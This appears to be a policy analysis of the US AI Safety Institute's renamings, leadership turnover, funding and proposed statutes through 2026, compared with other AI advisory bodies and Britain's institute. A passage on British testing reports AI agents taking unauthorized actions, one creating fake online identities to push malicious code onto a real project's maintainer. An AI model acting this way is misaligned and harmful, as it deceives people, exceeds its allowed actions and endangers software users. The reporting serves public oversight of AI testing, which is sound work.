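On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, as Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST on its own authority; neither an act of Congress nor Biden's order created it.

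In February 2024 the department made Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, the institute's first director. It also formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help with the guidelines. Choosing a presidential aide gave the institute access to the White House but made the director more likely to leave when the president did.

NIST announced the institute's first agreements with AI companies on August 29, 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute's staff test major new models before and after release, and in return the staff would suggest safety improvements. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute had signed both agreements before the presidential election. They were voluntary, so either company could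 have withdrawn afterward, but by January 2025 both had some experience working with the institute's testers.

### The change of president in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Developers no longer had to report safety tests, because only the order had required it. The institute stayed open because the department had created it separately. On January 23 Trump signed another order directing officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

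Kelly left in early February, and DOGE nearly made deep cuts to the institute. For about four months outsiders could not tell whether the administration meant to keep it, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI on June 3.

| | At the end of 2024 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home and legal basis | NIST, on the department's authority | The same |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, in force | Voluntary, in force |
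| Subjects of tests | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and the strength of safeguards | The same, with more on national security and on rival countries' models |
| Guidelines | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Work abroad | Building a network of AI safety institutes | Opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The agreements also carried over in practice. In September 2025 NIST described the center's work with both companies, in which testers had found security flaws in an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf and weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. At the end of that month the center published an evaluation in which it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack.

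The center probably survived partly because of its DeepSeek work. The administration wanted to beat China in AI and needed someone to measure Chinese models, and Biden's officials had already hired people who could. The new name and emphasis also let Lutnick present the center as his own. This is roughly the outcome that the democratic argument supports.

The handover still disrupted the center. It lost its director, and its future was uncertain for four months. Other staff left too, though it is hard to say how many left because of the change of president.

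### Three heads in four months

The administration hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. Chris Fall took the post the same month. He was an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

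Fall resigned in July, after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described the appointment as an interim arrangement from the outset. If so, the department had been without a long-term director since the April dismissal, and Fall's departure only made this visible. (Bennet also dates the change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI shortly before April 2026, when it was already ten months old.)

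Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but nearly sixteen weeks later the center still had none. Raman can defend the center at the top of NIST, but he also has a $1.85 billion agency to manage and cannot give much of his week to a unit with at most $10 million in funding.

The center's name changed again, to CAISSI, between late July and mid-October, as part of the government's switch to the term "super intelligence". The term is now also the title of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a page on the agency's AI work that long predates the switch. The second renaming seems not to have changed the center's tasks, though developers and foreign partners now have to learn its third name in three years.

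The loss of published reports is more serious. ABC News reports that in August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and that by November the center had stopped publishing its research.

That account is probably a little too sweeping. NIST lists a publication on GLM-5.3, the Chinese model released on August 14, so at least one came out around the time of the lawmakers' questions or later. The center may have kept publishing about Chinese models while withholding its results on American ones, which would fit both facts. If so, the public would now learn about flaws in models that few Americans use, but not in the ones they use daily. But a single publication is thin evidence for a policy, and the administration has not explained the change.

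Outsiders can no longer check most of the center's current work. Unpublished test results are useful only to the officials and companies that receive them, and a successor body might not know they exist.

By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may have asked because it prefers a tester that cannot regulate it. Still, it is unusual for a government to let a testing body weaken while a company it tests is asking for it to be strengthened.

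### The White House link

The White House became involved in the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, relays a senior Commerce official's account that in April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center with him.

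In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI policy.

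The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials told it that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and describe a shift toward the White House, but they differ on whether staff would move or only report.

Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings on topics such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials will soften or hide results to please the AI industry. The Trump administration has largely left the industry to police itself. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do.

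Others argue that working close to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The rest of government can easily overlook a small unit inside a standards agency. The center already has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and its results will have more effect if the people who run that framework see them first.

The center never had formal independence to lose, so the critics' case needs correcting on that point. Its directors have always worked for a political appointee, and in April the administration fired one within days. The White House link could still change who can delay or suppress a result. The halt in reports came some months after Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, which is consistent with White House influence over publication. The timing is equally consistent with an overworked center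 that had just lost its director, and nobody has produced evidence of an order to stop.

So far there is little evidence for the hopeful reading. In November the White House listed the spending it wanted Congress to add to the next temporary funding bill. This was an early opportunity to get the center a larger budget, if the administration intended to use its new prominence that way. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, mentions extra money for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires, among other priorities, but does not mention AI testing.

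The link also creates a risk for 2029. Kratsios and Cairncross are presidential appointees and will almost certainly leave when Trump does. In 2025 the center was part of a career agency that kept operating through the change of president. If its senior staff work at the White House in January 2029, they could lose their supervisors, and possibly their own posts, on the same day. The department could reduce this risk by lending the three officials to the White House for a fixed period, with a written right to return to NIST.

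### The center's money

Trump signed the act funding the Commerce Department for fiscal 2026 on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). NIST received $1.85 billion. The act's explanatory statement, which agencies normally follow, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ.

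NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but the center's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give it almost nothing and still comply. Even the full amount is about 0.5% of NIST's budget and about an eighth of what the British institute receives. It is also the same as in 2024, although AI companies now release more models, and models that can work alone for hours are probably slower and more expensive to test.

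Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The White House asked for $854 million for NIST, less than half the 2026 figure. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding local projects, which is $119 million less than in 2026, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats.

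The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted the text of its own bill on November 12. The committee still labels it a draft for a committee vote, and a blank June date on the first page suggests that the vote should have happened five months earlier. The bill would give the departments and agencies it covers $81.06 billion in total, compared with the $75.16 billion the White House requested. In an accompanying statement, the committee lists AI among the fields of research it wants to support at NIST and two other agencies.

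A temporary funding measure keeps the government open until December 11, and Congress will probably pass another. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the committee, said in November that he heard people talking only about an extension to February or March, not about finishing the regular bills. The White House has suggested March 31. Temporary measures generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so the center would stay at no more than $10 million until at least half the fiscal year had passed. The Congress elected in November would then decide its funding for the rest of the year.

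This delay also makes it harder for the center to compete with AI companies for staff. The center cannot safely offer new posts based on a budget that might arrive in April, and NIST may hold back money in case the final figure is lower.

### The bills that would write the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would establish the center by statute inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is twice the center's current funding ceiling and about a quarter of the budget of its British counterpart.

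Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want the number to endanger the bill. The committee left the funding question for later but added duties by voice vote. The center would have to help develop standards for AI agents, include research into how models reach their outputs, and follow progress in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

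The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as posted before the vote, describes how the center would work. The committee then adopted a substitute text, which it said made technical changes.

- The commerce secretary would appoint the director, acting through the under secretary who heads NIST. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.
- The director "may" publish evaluations of AI models but would not have to. Standards and guidelines would have to come out, after consultation with AI developers.
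- The government could not publish information that a company had given the center without the company's consent, or use it to regulate that company.
- The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap and withdrew it too.
- The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.
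- The section would expire five years after becoming law.

If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the center's statute would last until early 2032. It would protect the center through the January 2029 inauguration but lapse about a year before the next one, in 2033. It would also expire partway through the last year for which the bill authorizes money, which looks like an oversight. Supporters would have to win a renewal in a presidential election year, which is a poor time to ask Congress for one.

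Companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they know that the confidentiality rule stops the center's staff from passing what they learn to a regulator. But a company unhappy with a test result might argue that publishing it would break the rule by revealing information the company had provided. A clause stating that the center's own findings do not count as company information would settle this.

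The full House has not voted on the bill. As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the committee approved the bill on June 25. The bill has five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, so the obstacle is probably time and competing business more than party opposition. If the bill dies with this Congress, the unanimous committee vote would help a second attempt, but the new bill would have to go through every step again.

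Other House bills would do the same in different ways. H.R. 8516, as posted on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would require the director of NIST to establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the requirement would have little force in a year when Congress provided no money. The bill's statement of purpose covers the safety, security and reliability of AI systems.

The far more ambitious Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would put the center into law as part of a 269-page framework for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire an outside auditor, certified by the center, to check their compliance. Roll Call, apparently describing the same proposal, reports that Obernolte leads it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts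 Democrat, and that it would override many state AI laws. The act was still a draft in late June.

Certifying auditors would make the center much harder to neglect, because large companies would need it to comply with the law. It would also recreate the problem of the Ethics Advisory Board, unless the drafters named another office to certify auditors whenever the center cannot. The power to certify might strengthen a president's claim to control the director, given the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

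### Damage between administrations and within one

The table separates events affecting the center around the change of president from those well into Trump's second term. The last column shows how H.R. 9363 would have applied to each event if it had been law at the time.

| Event | Date | Change of president or same administration | Would H.R. 9363 have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order | January 2025 | Change | No, but the center did not depend on the order |
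| First director leaves | February 2025 | Change | No |
| DOGE threatens cuts | Early 2025 | Change | In part; the department would have had to keep a center of some size |
| New name and priorities | June 2025 | Change | The name, yes; the priorities, only within the duties listed |
| New director fired within days | April 2026 | Same | No |
| No permanent director | Since July 2026 | Same | No; the bill's three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
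| Reports stop appearing | By August 2026 | Same | No; publishing evaluations is optional |
| Name changes again | Autumn 2026 | Same | Yes |
| Staff report to the White House | Autumn 2026 | Same | No |

The bill therefore mainly guards against the danger of 2025, that a new administration might close the center, and would have done little about the events of 2026. That is reasonable in one respect, since a closed center is harder to restore than a leaderless one, which could resume publication within weeks of getting a new director. But a statute could also preserve an office that publishes nothing and has no permanent director, and Congress might feel less urgency to fix it because the center would still exist.

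Two small changes would address most of the 2026 damage. Congress could require a public summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It could also require the secretary to appoint a new director within, say, 120 days of a vacancy, and have a career deputy run the center until then. The president could still choose the director and set priorities. The secretary could still miss the deadline, as administrations often do, but members of Congress could cite the missed deadline.

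The two kinds of damage can't be separated completely. The officials who fired a director in April 2026 held power because of the 2024 election, and Harris might have kept Kelly and continued publishing results if she had won. The change of president may therefore have contributed to the events of 2026, but the record of 2025 suggests it was not the whole explanation. The administration kept the center's agreements, gave it new work and published its results through autumn 2025. The trouble began more than a year after the inauguration, once AI testing had become important enough for several offices to want control of it.

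Incoming presidents let the bioethics commissions end because they had little use for them, whereas the center's difficulty in 2026 seems to come partly from growing demand for it inside a government that had not decided who should be in charge. More attention from the White House may bring more of the same trouble unless a law or a written agreement between the offices settles who appoints the director, who sees the results and who decides whether to publish them.

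The vacancy also affects preparations for the next handover, because an acting head who must hand over all of NIST in 2028 will have little time for the center's part.

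## Other AI advisory bodies and institutes compared

In January 2025 Trump inherited several federal AI bodies besides the US AI center, with different legal bases. Congress had required the National AI Advisory Committee, the Department of Homeland Security had created a safety board on its own authority, and Biden had his own science council. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Comparing these bodies with the US center helps separate what was peculiar to the center from what tends to happen to such bodies.

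### Six checks

It is hard to say whether a body has "survived", because it may keep its name after its staff have gone, or its work may continue after the name is dropped. Six narrower questions are easier to answer, each comparing the body just before a new leader took office with its condition in late 2026.

- Legal basis: is the law, order or departmental decision that created the body still in force?
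- Name and mandate: does the body still have the same job, whatever its name?
- Leadership and staff: have enough people stayed, or successors arrived soon enough, for the work to go on?
- Money: does the body have roughly the funding it had before?
- Published work: has it published anything new under the new government?
- Agreements: do companies and foreign governments still share models and results with it?

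A government can neglect a body without changing its legal basis or name, so neither shows that the body is still active. Published work and agreements in use are better evidence, because people have to be working to produce them. However, an institute that publishes little may still be doing useful work in secret, as the US AI center may be now. Advisory committees seldom have agreements with companies, so agreements are useful evidence only for institutes.

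Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because a body can adjust to a new name in a few weeks but may never recover from losing its specialists.

### Three US advisory bodies after January 2025

The National AI Advisory Committee had the strongest legal basis, since the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the commerce secretary to establish it (NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024)). On January 28, 2025, eight days after the inauguration, its members voted for a draft report advising the new administration on ten areas of AI policy. They hoped to start a dialogue with Trump's AI officials and made American competitiveness their first priority (Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025)). Leading with competitiveness was a sensible way to approach a president who cared about it.

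That draft appears to be the committee's last public work, and it is unclear whether the committee still has members. The law behind the committee had not been repealed a year later, and in January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to help prepare for renewing it (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The committee's charter dates from October 2024, so it comes due for renewal around the end of 2026. If the Commerce Department lets the charter lapse, the committee cannot meet.

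Most of the older papers of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) are still available. NIST's *NAIAC document archive* (2025) lists them, but the October 2024 proceedings on AI and American workers are available only by email request.

In late April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board, which was to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. The board was due to first meet in early May (Gregory, *DHS establishes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board*). On January 20, 2025, the department's acting secretary ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees. In a letter that the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) published, a senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss everyone with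 no replacements ready.

On February 19 Trump gave three of his aides 30 days to name more committees that he should end. The Department of Homeland Security closed the board on March 7, before that deadline, along with seven other bodies. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) gives the same reason for all eight, that ending them was in the department's best interest. The board had lasted about ten months and closed 46 days into the new administration.

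The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had the weakest legal protection, since any president can end it with a signature. Trump replaced Biden's council with his own in January 2025. The new council was to have up to 24 members and "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). But he named no members until March 25, 2026, fourteen months later (Zeitzer, *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, 2026).

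Trump's new council has little in common with Biden's apart from its name. Mervis (2026), in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, counts 13 initial members, of whom only the physicist John Martinis is a working academic. Two-thirds of Biden's 30 members belonged to the National Academies. Trump's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD is the only member who also sat on Biden's council, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

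It is nevertheless the only one of the three that is clearly active in late 2026. Trump has asked it for a report on the risks of AI, according to a White House statement in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Some of the members run companies that build AI models or sell the chips for them, so they have a stake in how serious the risks appear, though they also know more than most outsiders about what the models can do.

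The president was the same in all three cases, so he cannot be the reason their outcomes differed. Stronger legal protection did not consistently go with a better outcome either. The National AI Advisory Committee has a statute but seems to have become inactive, while the council that any president could abolish has an assignment from the president himself. Whatever a committee's legal basis, the people in office probably decide whether anyone uses its advice. The statute may still matter later, because a future commerce secretary could revive the committee by renewing its charter and appointing members.

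The US AI center and the Homeland Security board each rested on a department's decision, but only the center survived. One difference is that the center had full-time staff producing results that the new administration wanted. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits the center's evaluations with earning the trust of industry and government, and notes that members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills to put the center into law. The federation was arguing for a bigger national center, so it had reason to praise the existing one, but nobody seems to have made a comparable effort to save the board.

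### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting where Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, heard the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe how fast AI was advancing. He announced it that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had made its testing software free for anyone to use (AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*). Labour won the general election in July, and Keir Starmer's government kept the institute.

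Labour had little reason to do otherwise. Its manifesto had promised to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and it needed people who understood those models. The British case therefore shows only how a sympathetic successor behaved. A government that had campaigned against AI regulation might have acted quite differently.

On February 14, 2025, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that its work did not center on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. The government also gave the institute a new team to study the criminal misuse of AI.

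Critics saw a bigger change, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* dates the move toward national security to before the renaming. Both accounts can be true, since the renaming could have formalized a change that had already happened. The institute's later work suggests that its research agenda stayed fairly broad. Its first public overview of two years of testing, published in December 2025, covered autonomous behavior and human influence as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry (UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025)). Researchers studying dangerous capabilities probably noticed little difference, but those studying discrimination would have had to do that work elsewhere.

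The institute was disrupted again in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. Labour stayed in power, but Burnham abolished the science and technology department that housed the institute. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that most of the department's work went to a new business department. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published on July 24, presents the move as part of a new AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser.

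Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random (Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*). This is a serious risk for the institute, whose value lies mostly in its specialists, but it is too early to know whether they are leaving. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute still had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The reorganization did cause confusion, and in late November the institute's website still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished.

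The institute's leadership has partly changed since the election. Oliver Ilott was director at the end of its first year, when he and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, wrote *Our First Year*. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung, who was appointed before the election, was still chief technology officer in May 2026, when she was also advising Starmer on AI.

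The institute kept testing during the move. From July 25 to 28, starting the day after the government's announcement, it ran 122 tests of AI agents on hacking tasks. It recorded 19 actions that it had not authorized, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false identities online to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the attempt failed. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same behavior.

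The British institute's move into the prime minister's office is relevant to the American argument about moving the center's staff closer to the White House. Within two weeks of the British move, the public could read unflattering results about two leading companies, so a head of government's involvement does not have to stop publication. But the British government announced the move openly and named the minister responsible, whereas the American arrangement became known through unnamed officials.

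### Money and law in Britain

The institute's budget is £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced an AI package that included £120 million for it, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). This would nearly double the budget if it covers one year, but if it covers two, it would come to £60 million a year, slightly less than the institute gets now.

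The institute still has no statutory basis in late 2026. The press had reported plans for a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day (Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). The government never introduced the bill, and the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its legislative program for the new session of Parliament, contained no AI bill (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026)).

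Parliament did pass the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by mid-October, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that month that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would not by itself protect the institute from a government that wanted to close it.

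The institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In July Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were letting the institute test their recent leading models before release. Later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and opposition members questioned Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). If the report is right, the institute lost important access through a company's decision, without any change of government.

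In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up this weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of a legal right to test models and of any power to halt a release. The committee praised the institute and wanted to protect its access to companies and talent. The committee's eleven members come from three parties, including the Conservatives, which is encouraging because the institute will one day face another change of government.

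### Canada, South Korea and the international network

Canada and South Korea both opened AI safety institutes in November 2024, and both institutes continued when the countries changed leaders soon afterward. In Canada, Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, but the Liberal Party stayed in power. In South Korea, the president declared martial law within a week of the institute's launch. Parliament impeached him, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition won the election in June 2025.

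South Korea is the closer parallel to the United States because a rival party took over. Its institute also had some support in law, since an AI act that parliament passed in December 2024 allows, but does not require, the science minister to run one. Neither country is a strong test of continuity, because the institutes were only months old when power changed hands and had few results or agreements to lose.

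Governments set up an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Trump took office two months later, and his administration instructed the US AI center to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. The network continues as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute still uses it to share methods with its counterparts, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, and has a separate agreement with Australia's institute.

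Britain seems to have taken on more of the network's leadership. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and would publish advice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). It is unclear how large a role the US AI center now plays. The network can function without its founding chair if another member has the staff and money to organize it, but it would lose a good deal if American testers, who work in the same country as most of the leading developers, stopped sharing their findings.

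The word "safety" has disappeared from nearly all these names. The British and American institutes dropped it in 2025, the network followed, and in June 2026 NIST removed it from the name of the center's consortium of companies and universities (Edwards 2026, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*). Most of the work continued, so a name change is weak evidence that an institute is in trouble.

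### The results side by side

The table applies the six checks to the five bodies with enough history to compare.

| Check | US AI center | National AI Advisory Committee | Homeland Security board | President's science council | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Kept (department's decision) | Kept (statute) | Ended March 2025 | Replaced by Trump's own order | Kept (ministers' decision) |
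| Name and mandate | Two new names; more on national security | Unchanged in law | Ended | Same name; emphasis on competitiveness | New name; bias and free speech ruled out |
| Leadership and staff | First director left; no permanent director since July 2026 | Unclear | Members dismissed on January 20, 2025 | Empty for 14 months; one member of Biden's council returned | New directors; technical staff grew from 30 to over 100 |
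| Money | At most $10 million a year, as before | Unclear | Ended | Needs little | £66 million a year; £120 million announced |
| Published work | Continued in 2025; largely stopped by August 2026 | Draft advice in January 2025, apparently nothing since | Ended | Report on AI risks requested | Continued |
| Agreements | In force | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | In use, though one company reportedly withheld a model |

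The British institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister without a statute, so a body can survive without one. The National AI Advisory Committee has a statute but has not stayed active, so a statute is not enough to keep a committee working. The US AI center passed most of the checks in 2025 but failed those on leadership and publication in 2026, so anyone who had checked only once, a year after the inauguration, would have been too optimistic.

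Five cases are too few to show how much a statute improves a body's odds of survival. Lewis's study of federal agencies is much better evidence for that. The four American bodies also faced the same president, so they are good evidence of how Trump's administration treated different kinds of body, but much weaker evidence of how presidents behave in general. The British institute did best, but the new governing party already wanted what it offered, and a prime minister with a majority could have closed it regardless of its legal status.

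The comparison also mixes institutes with committees. The two institutes in the table had staff, budgets and agreements, and both are still open. The committees offered only their members' advice, and their fates varied widely. Staff and agreements may protect a body better than a statute does, but the governments concerned also wanted AI models tested, which could explain why the institutes survived. None of these cases is enough to distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be an institute with strong staff and agreements under a government that saw no use for testing.

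One may come in 2029. The United States will have a new president that January, and Britain must hold a general election by August.
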